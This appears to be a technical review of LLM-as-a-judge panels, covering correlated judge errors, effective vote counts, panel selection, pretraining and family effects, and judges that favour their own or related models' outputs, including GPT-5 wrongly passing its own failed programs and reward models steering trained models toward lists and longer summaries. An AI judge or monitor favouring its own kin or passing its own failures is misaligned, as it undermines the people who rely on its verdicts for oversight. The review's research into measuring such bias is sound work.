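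Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing from the 100 labels on each item, and these panels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. The figure is below ten even though people labelled independently, because they too find some items harder than others. Panels of models scored about half as high, although this comparison favours people, since the correct answer is whatever most of those same people chose.

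In all four tests, judges choose from two or three labels. Grading a long answer on a scale gives them more ways to differ, and their errors could be more or less correlated there. The closest evidence comes from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which compared the median score of several judges with the score of the most accurate judge among them on seven rubric-scored datasets. The median wasn't clearly better on any of the seven, even with more capable judges.

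### Three counts for the same 32 judges

If people disagree about an item, a panel could aim to reproduce their disagreement instead of the majority label. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used this idea to test 32 newer models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on the same three language-inference datasets. It also tested a different panel of 32 on online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. It found that a panel's effective size depends on what the panel is for.

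| What the count measures | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong against the majority label | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 | 1.68 |
| Recovery of the human label distribution | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 | 1.49 |
| Spectral diversity | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 | 2.84 |

The top row uses the formula for effective votes. On language inference, the 32 judges were worth no more effective votes than Kohli's nine. Their error correlations, calculated from these figures, were between 0.43 and 0.49, higher than Kohli's 0.33 to 0.39. The panels differ in too many ways to say why. For example, the larger panel has several models from most of its providers.

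For the middle row, Li and colleagues compared the share of judges choosing each label with the share of people choosing it. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% the third, a perfect panel splits its votes the same way. They then calculated how many randomly chosen people would, on average, match the human split as closely as the panel did. On MNLI, 32 judges matched it about as closely as 2.3 people would. They estimate that adding more judges of the same kind could raise this to only about 2.4.

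Spectral diversity measures how many different ways the judges depart from the human distribution. It replaces φ in the formula with the mean squared correlation between the judges' deviations. Squaring reduces a correlation of 0.4 to 0.16, which makes the count higher. On MNLI, this change alone raises the count from 1.97 to 3.54. Measuring deviations from the full human distribution, instead of scoring each judgment as right or wrong, raises it to 4.23, and expressing it as a number of people adds the remaining 0.01.

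Squaring also removes the sign of a correlation, so two judges that always disagree look the same as two that always agree. Li and colleagues illustrate this with items on which people split evenly between two labels. In one panel of four, judges A and B are identical, and so are C and D. In another, B always votes against A, and D against C. Both panels have the same spectral diversity, but only the second reproduces the even split perfectly, because its opposing votes cancel.

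The two lower counts are the relevant ones for most pipelines. A pass-or-fail safety test depends on whether the verdicts are right, while a study of how divided people are depends on recovering the distribution. Spectral diversity is mainly useful for choosing panel members.

### The panel against its best member

Verga and colleagues' panel beat its average member but not always its best one, and the same pattern appears in the larger studies. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, 4.5 points below the panel's 72.0%. The best judge matched the panel on MNLI and beat it by 2.5 to 6.5 points on the other three tests. The panel of 32 beat its average member on all three language-inference datasets, but beat its best member only on SNLI.

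However, the best judge changed from task to task, as it did in Verga and colleagues' tests, so finding it takes reference labels. Qwen3-32B was the most accurate on MNLI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench. Claude alone beat the panel by 6.5 points on SNLI and 2.8 on RewardBench, but lost to it by 3.7 on MNLI. In the study of 32 judges, Grok 4.6 had the lowest accuracy on MNLI and the highest on AlphaNLI. Without labels for the task, a panel is still a reasonable protection against choosing a bad judge.

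More elaborate ways of combining the votes made little difference. In Kohli's tests, Dawid–Skene estimation closed 10.5% of the AlphaNLI shortfall but lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%. Weighting judges by their accuracy added 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing elsewhere. The judges' accuracies on MNLI ran from 64% to 72%, and weights that similar rarely change a verdict. A method that also accounted for the correlations closed 20.6% of the shortfall on RewardBench but scored 2.5 points below a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

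Kohli concludes that correlated votes are the bottleneck and that no weighting scheme can overcome them. But relying entirely on the best judge is also a weighting scheme, and in the same figures it closes 46% of the shortfall on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. This suggests that correlation limits what a panel can achieve, but that these methods also gave too little weight to a clearly better judge.

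Other sets of models give similar results. *SLMJury* tested all ten panels of three that can be formed from its five best judges. The most accurate panel reached 89.61% at three times the cost of the best single judge, which reached 89.55%. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) studied models that answer questions rather than judge answers. Panels of three beat their strongest member in 10%, 5% and 0.6% of cases on three benchmarks. These rates are low partly because many of the panels will have combined a strong model with two much weaker ones.

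At least one panel with few effective votes did beat all its members. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used 21 judges, seven models with three prompts each, to decide whether a product description supports a claim such as "colour: silver". The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.36, so the panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes. Its majority vote matched the final labels on 95.0% of items, and no single judge did better. An expert also checked 100 of the items on which all 21 judges agreed with the existing label, and overturned none.

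Two things make this result look better than it is. First, the team accepted a label without human review whenever the majority agreed with the one on file, which happened for 89% of items. If the majority was wrong on one of those items, a judge that correctly dissented was marked wrong. The effect is probably small, because a check of 400 such items overturned only 12 labels. Second, finding no errors in 100 items is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. Even 3% is well below the 9.1% that Kohli found for unanimous verdicts from a panel with nearly the same number of effective votes. The most likely reason is that the tasks differ, since a product description usually settles the question and many of the language-inference items don't.

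### Asking one model several times

Running the same judge repeatedly is the easiest way to get more votes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested this on LLMBar, a set of pairwise comparisons designed to mislead judges, with the temperature at 0.7 so that answers could vary. Repeated votes by the same Qwen3 model had error correlations of 0.944 to 0.972, so five votes were equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.05 independent votes. For the MiniMax models, the correlations were 0.664 to 0.706, and five votes were equivalent to 1.3 to 1.4 independent votes.

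The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of items with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The increase from one vote to five is about eight more correct verdicts out of 419. Five independent votes would have lowered accuracy to 43%, because when each vote is right less than half the time, the majority of independent votes is right even less often.

The same experiment offers a check on whether a single correlation can predict a panel's accuracy. The researchers assumed that a judge's chance of being right varies from item to item according to a beta distribution, with the average set by the judge's accuracy and the spread by its error correlation. They then calculated how often a majority would be right. On LLMBar, the result was typically within 0.8 percentage points of the observed accuracy, whereas assuming independence gave an error of 7.8 points. Because they estimated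 the correlations from the same votes, the close match shows that the model fits those votes but doesn't test how well it would predict new ones.

Repeating a judgement helps more when the judge is unstable. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) had three models check three times whether summaries matched their source articles, and measured balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity.

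| Judge | Agreement with itself (1 = perfect) | One run | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% |

The most stable judge gained least from repeated runs, but it was also the most accurate with a single run. Switching to a better judge would have improved accuracy far more than running a poor one repeatedly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), by contrast, Llama 3 8B was more stable than Qwen2.5 7B, giving the same score in all three runs on 97.3% of items compared with 92.3%, but its scores matched human ratings less well than Qwen's.

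Varying the prompt helps a little more than repeating the same one, but less than using a different model. Scarinci and colleagues reached 89.9% accuracy with three prompts for one model and 91.8% with one prompt for each of three models. When Li and colleagues changed the order of the answer options, many verdicts changed, but the panel's diversity barely did.

### Choosing members by error overlap

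The most accurate judges may not make the best panel if they share their mistakes. Turkmen and colleagues proved that picking the most accurate models is optimal when their errors are independent. When errors are correlated, a less accurate model can contribute more if it tends to be right where the others are wrong.

Li and colleagues tested this on every possible panel of five and of seven from their 32 judges, more than three million panels per dataset. On all four datasets and at both panel sizes, they could improve on the panel of the most accurate judges in both accuracy and spectral diversity by replacing at most two members. When they chose the most diverse panel that was still more accurate than the original, diversity rose by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. When they chose the most accurate panel instead, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 2.7 points.

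The five most accurate judges on SNLI were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5, Qwen3.7-plus, Qwen3.8-max and GLM-5.1. The search replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of all 32, and Qwen3.8-max, the fourth best, with Claude Haiku 4.5, ranked 30th, and DeepSeek V3.2, ranked last. The panel's accuracy rose from 86.85% to 87.10%, its spectral diversity rose by 56%, and it came closer to the human label distribution.

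The gains in accuracy are weak evidence, because Li and colleagues chose and scored the panels on the same items. With 1,000 items, a gain of 0.1 percentage points is one more correct verdict, and a search through thousands of panels will usually find one that gets a few more items right by luck. When they repeated the search on the complete language-inference datasets with six of the judges replaced, diversity rose by 24% to 48%, but accuracy rose by only 0.03 to 0.26 points. Removing redundant judges clearly makes a panel more diverse, but it is still unclear whether it makes the verdicts more accurate on new items.

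Turkmen and colleagues did test their selections on new items. Their models classified proposed answers to exam questions as correct or incorrect, which is close to what a judge does. The method starts with the most accurate model. It then keeps adding the model whose answers reveal most about the correct label, given the answers of those already chosen, until the panel is full. On medical questions, the method picked five models from four developers. This panel had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. On general-knowledge questions, its panel of six had an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate models.

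Selecting judges only for their differences can make a panel worse. A variant of the method that penalised overlap more heavily chose GPT-4.1-nano, one of the weakest models available, as its third member, and the variant's error rate on the medical questions levelled off at about 17.3%. Kim found that a common measure of diversity closely tracked low average accuracy (rank correlation of at least 0.967 on all three benchmarks), so someone who used it to assemble a panel would mostly be picking weak models.

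Choosing members this way also takes a lot of labels. For the medical questions, Turkmen and colleagues used about 6,700 labelled items to select the models and learn how to combine their answers. Measuring a panel's effective number of votes takes far fewer items. Kohli's estimate settled after 200 to 300.

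## When do shared training data or a shared model family make judges err together?

Choosing judges whose errors overlap least requires labelled items, and many pipelines have few or none. A common substitute is to pick judges from different companies. This works only if models share mistakes because they share a developer. It helps little if they share mistakes because every developer trains on much the same text, or because some items mislead any model.

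### Five possible causes

An ideal experiment would change one cause and hold everything else fixed.

| Possible cause of shared error | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Overlapping pretraining text | Train one architecture on separate bodies of text, then fine-tune every copy in the same way |
| Training on another model's output | Train one copy of a base model on the other model's output and one copy on human text, then compare both with that other model |
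| Similar preference data | Fine-tune copies of one base model on different sets of preferences |
| Common architecture | Train different architectures on the same text |
| Items that are hard for any model | Compare judges only on items of equal difficulty |

Pretraining a large model is too expensive to repeat just to vary the text or the architecture. Most evidence therefore comes from already released models, which differ in several ways at once. Two Llama models share a developer, an architecture, much of their pretraining text and probably their preference data, so a high error correlation between them could come from any of these.

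Hard questions can make models' errors correlate even if the models share no training. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 yes-or-no questions, and lists overlapping data, similar preference training and similar architectures as possible reasons. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), and the outcome is the same for all three models. If two forecasters guess at random, independently of each other and of events, their errors can be just as correlated. For example, if their guesses have a variance of 0.05 and half the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25, and the errors have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05) = 0.83, about as high as the reported figures.

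*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* has a better control. Kohli grouped the MNLI items by how much people disagreed about them and shuffled each judge's errors within each group. This preserves the judges' error rates and the effect of human disagreement, but breaks every other link between the judges. The mean error correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. Human disagreement therefore doesn't explain most of the correlation, though some of it may still come from items that are hard only for models.

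### Company, architecture and accuracy

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. They used answers from more than 350 released models on two public leaderboards, with 349 models on Hugging Face's and 71 on Stanford's Helm. On Helm, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

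The team also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, which is close to pointwise judging. They measured how strongly the models' departures from a person's ratings were correlated, then used a regression to estimate the influence of company, architecture and accuracy on this correlation. In the table, the baseline is roughly the value for two models of average accuracy from different companies. The accuracy row adds up the regression's terms for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

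| | Hugging Face | Helm | CV ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (not significant) |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | not tested | not tested |
| Both models more accurate | +0.050 | +0.135 | +0.086 |

On Hugging Face, sharing both company and architecture raises agreement by 0.142, almost three times the effect of accuracy. On Helm, accuracy has six times the effect of sharing a company. Part of the apparent architecture effect may come from shared weights, because a model with the same architecture as Llama may also have started from Llama's published weights.

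Models from different companies can also make nearly identical errors. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. The same figure was 97% for two of Meta's Llama models, one of which seems to be a vision version built on a close relative of the other.

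The 60% average is weaker evidence of shared training than it looks, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose every question has one tempting wrong option, which models choose 75% of the time when they err, and they split the remaining 25% evenly between the other two. Two unrelated models would then agree on 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of their joint errors. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores how tempting each wrong answer is and how hard each question is. No one can convert the measure into an effective number of votes either. On a pass-or-fail verdict, for example, two judges that are both wrong always agree, whether or not their errors are related.

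Error correlation can rise as models improve, even if their training becomes no more alike. Suppose 10% of items mislead any model 90% of the time, and errors are otherwise independent. Two weak models that also err on 30% of ordinary items have an error correlation of 0.14. Two strong models that err on only 5% of ordinary items have a correlation of 0.56, because most of their remaining errors are on the misleading items. Yet the strong models are both wrong on only 8.3% of all items, compared with 16.2% for the weak ones. A high correlation between two accurate judges is therefore no reason to replace them with worse ones, though it suggests that a third judge of the same kind will add little.

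Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. Each firm used a language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms using 20 different models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas independent random rankings would have left out 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job. The share with no interview was somewhat higher when all the models came from one company, or when each firm used the newest model from one of five companies, but both increases were small compared with the effect of every firm using the same model.

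### Family comparisons among judges

Two studies have compared same-family and cross-family pairs of judges directly. The 2026 conference version of *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, by Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, used ten judges. An Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, represents the link between each pair of judges by a number called a coupling. For a given true label, it makes the probability of a set of votes J, each either 1 or 0, proportional to

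exp(sum over judges of h_j × J_j + sum over pairs of W_jk × J_j × J_k)

Here h_j is judge j's own tendency to vote 1, and W_jk is the coupling between judges j and k. With the true label and all other votes held fixed, the odds that j votes 1 are e^(W_jk) times higher when k votes 1 than when k votes 0. A coupling of 0.4 multiplies the odds by about 1.5, and a coupling of zero means the two judges' votes have no direct link.

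| Task | Anthropic pairs | Meta pairs | DeepSeek pair | Cross-family pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of search results | 0.400 | 0.397 | 0.475 | 0.375 |
| Toxicity of comments | 0.441 | 0.488 | 0.572 | 0.296 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.316 | 0.152 | 0.098 | 0.111 |

Coupling is higher within families than between them in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception is DeepSeek on summaries, although the study's poster describes within-family couplings as consistently higher. The DeepSeek figures come from one pair of models, so both this exception and DeepSeek's high values on the other tasks are weak evidence. The size of the family effect also depends on the task. On relevance, the effect is almost absent: a vote of 1 from another Anthropic judge multiplies the odds that an Anthropic judge votes 1 by 1.49, and a vote of 1 from a judge in another family multiplies them by 1.45.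 On toxicity, the figures are 1.55 and 1.34.

Like Dawid–Skene estimation, the method infers the true label from the votes, so the couplings probably understate errors that the whole panel shares. The couplings can still show which judges resemble each other more than they resemble the rest of the panel.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* used human labels and found only a small family effect. On MNLI, the error correlation was 0.437 between the two OpenAI judges and 0.435 between the two Meta judges, on average 0.047 above the cross-family mean of 0.389. On RewardBench, the difference was 0.109. By the formula for effective votes, a same-family pair there is worth about 1.30 votes and a cross-family pair about 1.39. These estimates are rough because only two of the 36 pairs were from the same family.

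Correlations for cross-family pairs on MNLI ranged from 0.161 to 0.603, a spread more than nine times the average difference between same-family and cross-family pairs. The three most correlated pairs were all cross-family: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.603), GPT-4o with Claude (0.588), and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3 (0.564). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest cross-family correlation (0.161).

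Kohli also formed a panel from the most accurate judge in each of the seven families. It was worth 1.93 effective votes, which Kohli compares with 2.18 for all nine judges. Part of that gap is due to the panel's smaller size, since panels of any seven of the nine judges average 2.09. The panel with one judge per family was still 0.16 below that average. Its 1.93 effective votes imply a mean error correlation of about 0.438, so these judges from different families were on average as closely correlated as two judges from the same family.

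One reason is that the rule dropped GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Scout, the less accurate members of their families. When Kohli removed judges from the full panel one at a time, removing Scout reduced the effective votes the most, and GPT-4o-mini tied with Qwen3-32B for second. In this case, a weaker model from a family already on the panel added more independence than most of the strong models from other families.

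Dependence between judges can be useful if the rule for combining their votes accounts for it. Suppose two judges usually agree when the true label is 0 and usually disagree when it is 1. If both vote 1, their agreement may be stronger evidence for 0 than their votes are for 1. The most flexible Ising model, which lets couplings differ by label, reached 91.2% accuracy on relevance (against 82.0% for the majority-vote baseline), 79.2% on toxicity (against 69.4%) and 80.1% on summaries (against 73.7%). In an earlier version with six judges, the gains over a weighted majority were 7 to 8 points after training on 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items.

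These gains are much larger than those Kohli found with other combination rules. The tasks, judges and methods all differ, so it isn't clear which difference explains the larger gains. Still, the gains are evidence against the claim that no combination rule can help a panel of correlated judges.

### Experiments on shared pretraining

Comparisons of released models can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. *Helping or Herding?*, by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google (2023), comes closest to a controlled test. It studies reward models, which developers fine-tune on human preferences to score responses, usually for training another model. The researchers pretrained a small language model, T5, from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and which sample of a shared body of web text the model saw. They then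 fine-tuned each of the five models five times, again changing only the seed.

All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on data like their training data. The team then checked how often two of them picked the same summary as the best from a set of candidates. These are the results for the largest models, which have 3 billion parameters.

| Number of summaries | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs | Chance |
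|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.9% | 78.1% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 56.7% | 40.0% | 6.3% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 26.2% | 1.6% |

All 25 reward models had the same architecture, preference data and source of pretraining text, but those that also shared a pretraining run were more alike and less useful as a panel. When a single reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, its choice beat an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five reward models raised this to 87.3% if they shared a pretraining run and to 90.0% if they came from different runs.

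A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged these wins, so it may have shared some of the same errors. When PaLM 2, a separate language model, also judged the outputs, panels from different pretraining runs still did better on summaries. For helpfulness in dialogue, its judgements showed no significant difference between the two kinds of panel when they chose among 32 responses.

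Using reward models from different pretraining runs did not remove the most important errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a model on the averaged scores of five of these reward models, about half of its answers to users contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Training on each reward model alone generally pushed outputs in the same direction, so averaging the scores did not prevent these errors. The reward models shared preference data, architecture and source of text, and any of these could be a cause because the experiment did not vary them.

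*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why repeating only the fine-tuning helps less than repeating the pretraining too. Let q be the chance that a fine-tuned model errs on an item, given the pretrained model it started from. If k models start from the same pretrained model, the chance that all err is the average of q^k over possible pretrained models. If each starts from a separately pretrained model, the chance is (the average of q)^k, which is never larger.

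For example, suppose half of all pretraining runs produce models with a 50% chance of error on some item, and the other half produce models with a 10% chance. The probability that three models all err is 0.3³ = 2.7% if they come from separate runs, and (0.5³ + 0.1³) / 2 = 6.3% if they come from the same run. Fine-tuning the models again doesn't change which pretrained model they started from.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own and each other's instruction data. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in the question. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same fine-tuning data. Results from versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that others had fine-tuned on the same two datasets supported this finding.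 But OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining text, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

Reward models show the same persistence. For *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten reward models score single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Google's Gemma scored words about relationships, such as "love", higher, while those built on Llama gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom. The difference persisted when the team trained its own reward models on both bases with identical preference data and settings. The experiment shows that identical preference data does not erase differences between base models, but scoring one-word answers is far from normal judging, and a preference for "love" over "freedom" isn't an error.

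*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that a reward model's base model and its preference data each separately affected which models' responses it favoured.

Evidence on training with another model's output is less direct. *TokenPrint* (2026) measures how similar models are in the tokens (words or parts of words) they favour. After a Llama-based model was trained on a DeepSeek model's output, its rate of favouring the same first token as DeepSeek-V3 was 0.10 higher, although the two models share no weights. Models of different sizes trained separately on identical text had a similarity of 0.349, close to that of a base model and its fine-tuned version (0.332) and about twice that of unrelated models (0.166). This suggests that shared text can make models alike without shared weights, but the models trained on identical text also shared an architecture and training recipe. Models that favour the same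 tokens also may not make the same mistakes.

### When one judge audits another

Judges on a panel usually vote separately, but Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, had a second judge read the first one's reasoning and answer before giving the final verdict. They expected a judge from another family to catch more errors because its blind spots would differ. The questions came from university-level exams, and each prompt contained a misleading cue: a claim that most people chose a wrong answer, an expert's endorsement, an irrelevant remark, or the user's own opinion.

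In the cross-family test, Qwen2.5-72B judged first and one of five models from other families judged second. In the same-family test, the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B judged first and Qwen2.5-72B judged second. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four kinds of cue.

| Second judge | Judging alone | After reading the first judge's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (same family) | 77.6% | 80.7% |
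| GPT-4o | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| GLM-5 | 77.4% | 77.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 84.6% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.0% | 62.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 88.6% | 60.5% |

The same-family pair beat four of the five cross-family pairs, but the comparison is confounded because the first judge changed along with the second. A fair test would have another Qwen model audit Qwen2.5-72B, which Wang and colleagues did not do. They emphasise the comparison with GPT-4o, which beat the same-family pair on three of the four cues. In another test, the judge chose between two responses after the user had stated a preference. All five cross-family pairs (45.0% to 53.0%) beat the same-family pair (40.5%), but this comparison has the same confound.

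A judge can adopt another judge's mistake if it reads that judge's argument first, even if the two were trained differently. Kimi was the most accurate model in the table on its own, and the least similar to the rest by the study's measure of how differently models respond. After it read Qwen's reasoning, its accuracy on questions with a false claim about the majority fell from 87.5% to 40.0%. A panel should therefore collect its verdicts separately.

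Wang and colleagues found that the best auditor for Qwen's errors depended on the cue. GPT-4o was best for three cues, and GLM-5 was best when the cue was the user's opinion. Choosing the auditor by type of cue raised accuracy to 88.4% on held-out questions. This is no better than using Kimi alone, so choosing auditors this way makes sense mainly when a pipeline cannot replace its first judge.

### Which choices change more than the brand name

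A judge from another company adds least to a panel when it started from the same pretrained weights as another judge or learned from the same model's output. The documentation of open models often names the base model, and sometimes the model's name does too. For example, Wang and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B under DeepSeek, but as its name indicates, it is a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's output. On a panel with a Qwen judge and a DeepSeek judge, it would be related to both. Lineage is harder to check for closed models, and the only sign of a shared origin may be a near-perfect match on wrong answers, like that between text-unicorn and Palmyra.

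Judges are more likely to make different errors if they were pretrained separately than if they differ only in fine-tuning, prompt or run. Models from different companies usually have separate pretraining, so choosing judges from different companies is a sensible default when there are no labels. The expected benefit is modest. In Kohli's tests, this choice lowered the error correlation between two judges by 0.05 to 0.11, and judges may still share the most widespread errors if their companies train on similar web text and similar preferences.

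Mixing strong and weaker models sometimes lowers the correlation between judges' errors more than adding another company's best model does, but it is worth doing only if the combined verdicts become more accurate on labelled items.

With a few hundred labelled items, a team can measure directly how much its judges' errors overlap and rely much less on company names. On MNLI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were together worth 1.25 effective votes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout were worth 1.72, although both pairs combine models from different companies.

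## Do judges favour models related to them, and does a mixed panel cancel this?

A judge can score a candidate too highly because the two are related. This is called self-preference when they are the same model and family preference when they belong to the same family. It differs from error correlation, in which two judges misjudge the same items, so a panel can have this problem even if its judges err independently. For example, if one of three judges favours a candidate from its own family, its extra votes raise that candidate's score.

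### Separating favouritism from quality

If a Qwen judge picks Qwen's response in 62% of comparisons, it may be biased, or Qwen's responses may simply be better. The 62% figure alone isn't enough to tell which. If the responses are better, judges from other families would pick them often too.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges favour responses from their own model family. It used four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family supplied one response to each of 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared all six pairs of responses in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments. No judge compared responses it had written, so the test measures family preference rather than self-preference.

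A judge's support for a response is 1 if the response wins in both orders, 0 if it loses in both and 0.5 if the winner changes with the order. The third and fourth columns below follow from the published figures, because each judge's support for the four families must average 0.5.

| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's support for other families | Apparent preference | Support from the other three judges | Corrected lift |
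|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.160 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.057 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.056 | 0.509 | 0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | 0.076 |

The apparent preference compares candidates under one judge. It makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge impartial. But the other judges also favoured Qwen's responses most and Yi's least, and across the four families the apparent preference correlates at 0.95 with the candidate's estimated strength. The corrected lift compares judges on the same candidate, and by this measure the Qwen and Yi judges are equally biased.

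The algebra shows why. Write judge j's support for candidate c as 0.5 + b_c + g_jc, where b_c is the candidate's general strength and g_jc is whatever this judge adds for this candidate in particular. The b terms sum to zero, and so do the g terms for each judge and for each candidate. For family f,

apparent preference = 4/3 × (b_f + g_ff)

corrected lift = 4/3 × g_ff

Only the first contains the candidate's strength.

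All four lifts, from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, are statistically significant. On 248 pairs where two people had agreed on a label, controlling for that label did not reduce the family effect. A repeat with smaller judges gave almost the same average lift (0.066, against 0.067). But the average depends on which judges are on the panel, and falls to 0.037 without the Qwen judge.

Position bias probably hides some of the family preference. The judges reversed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the order changed, and each reversal gives both sides half a point, whatever the judge's family preference. On the pairs with consistent verdicts, the average lift was 0.211. Awuni and colleagues rightly do not treat this as the true value, because selecting consistent pairs also changes which judges and items count.

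Human ratings offer another way to control for quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had people rate 5,364 responses from nine models, and the same nine models then scored them as judges. Leaving out a term for the quality being rated, such as helpfulness, their regression is

judge's score = judge's leniency + slope × human score + self bonus + family bonus + error

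GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave inflated scores to their own responses and to those of other models in their families. Llama 3 8B scored its own responses too low.

This method needs accurate human ratings, and the raters' chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.28. If noisy ratings understate how much better a strong model's responses are, the rest of the quality gap appears in the regression as self-preference. The same error would make a weak model appear biased against its own responses. Some of the contrast between GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B could therefore still come from the quality of their responses. Awuni and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem because every judge sees the same responses.

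### Approving wrong answers

On tasks where a program can check the answer, researchers can look only at a candidate's failures, where any approval is a mistake. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 judges decide whether responses met individual pass-or-fail criteria. For each judge they calculated

self-preference ratio = rate of wrongly passing its own failures / rate of wrongly passing unrelated models' failures

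A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On IFEval, a test of following simple instructions such as "no commas", the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were clearly above 1. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20.15 for GPT-5. GPT-5 also wrongly passed failed outputs from related models about 12 times as often as failed outputs from unrelated models.

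GPT-5's ratio compares two small error rates, because its verdicts on LiveCodeBench were 97% correct. The ratio may also be high partly because GPT-5's failed programs contain subtler bugs than weaker models' programs do. When Pombal and colleagues grouped responses by how often all the judges misjudged them, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three groups, and to zero in the easiest group. Subtle bugs explain part of the ratio, but apparently not all of it.

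Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a stricter control. A judge that has answered a question wrongly may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, whoever wrote it. The study therefore compared the judge's vote for its own wrong answer with its vote for another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 54.1% chance of winning, 20.0 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own a 32.9% chance, 4.7 points less than it gave the others.

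Over 37,448 comparisons, this control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. A large reduction is unsurprising, because a judge that guesses at random votes for its own wrong answer half the time, and the control removes all of that apparent self-preference. The remainder is substantial for some models, including the larger Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.3 70B on general-knowledge questions. Some of the control answers also seem to come from models related to the judge. If so, the method subtracts family preference along with uncertainty, and is a poor measure of how large family preference is.

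### Shared mistakes and familiar text

A judge that would give the same wrong answer as the model it is grading will mark that answer correct, so a judge can overrate a similar model even if it doesn't favour that model's style. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested this using CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), a measure of model similarity.

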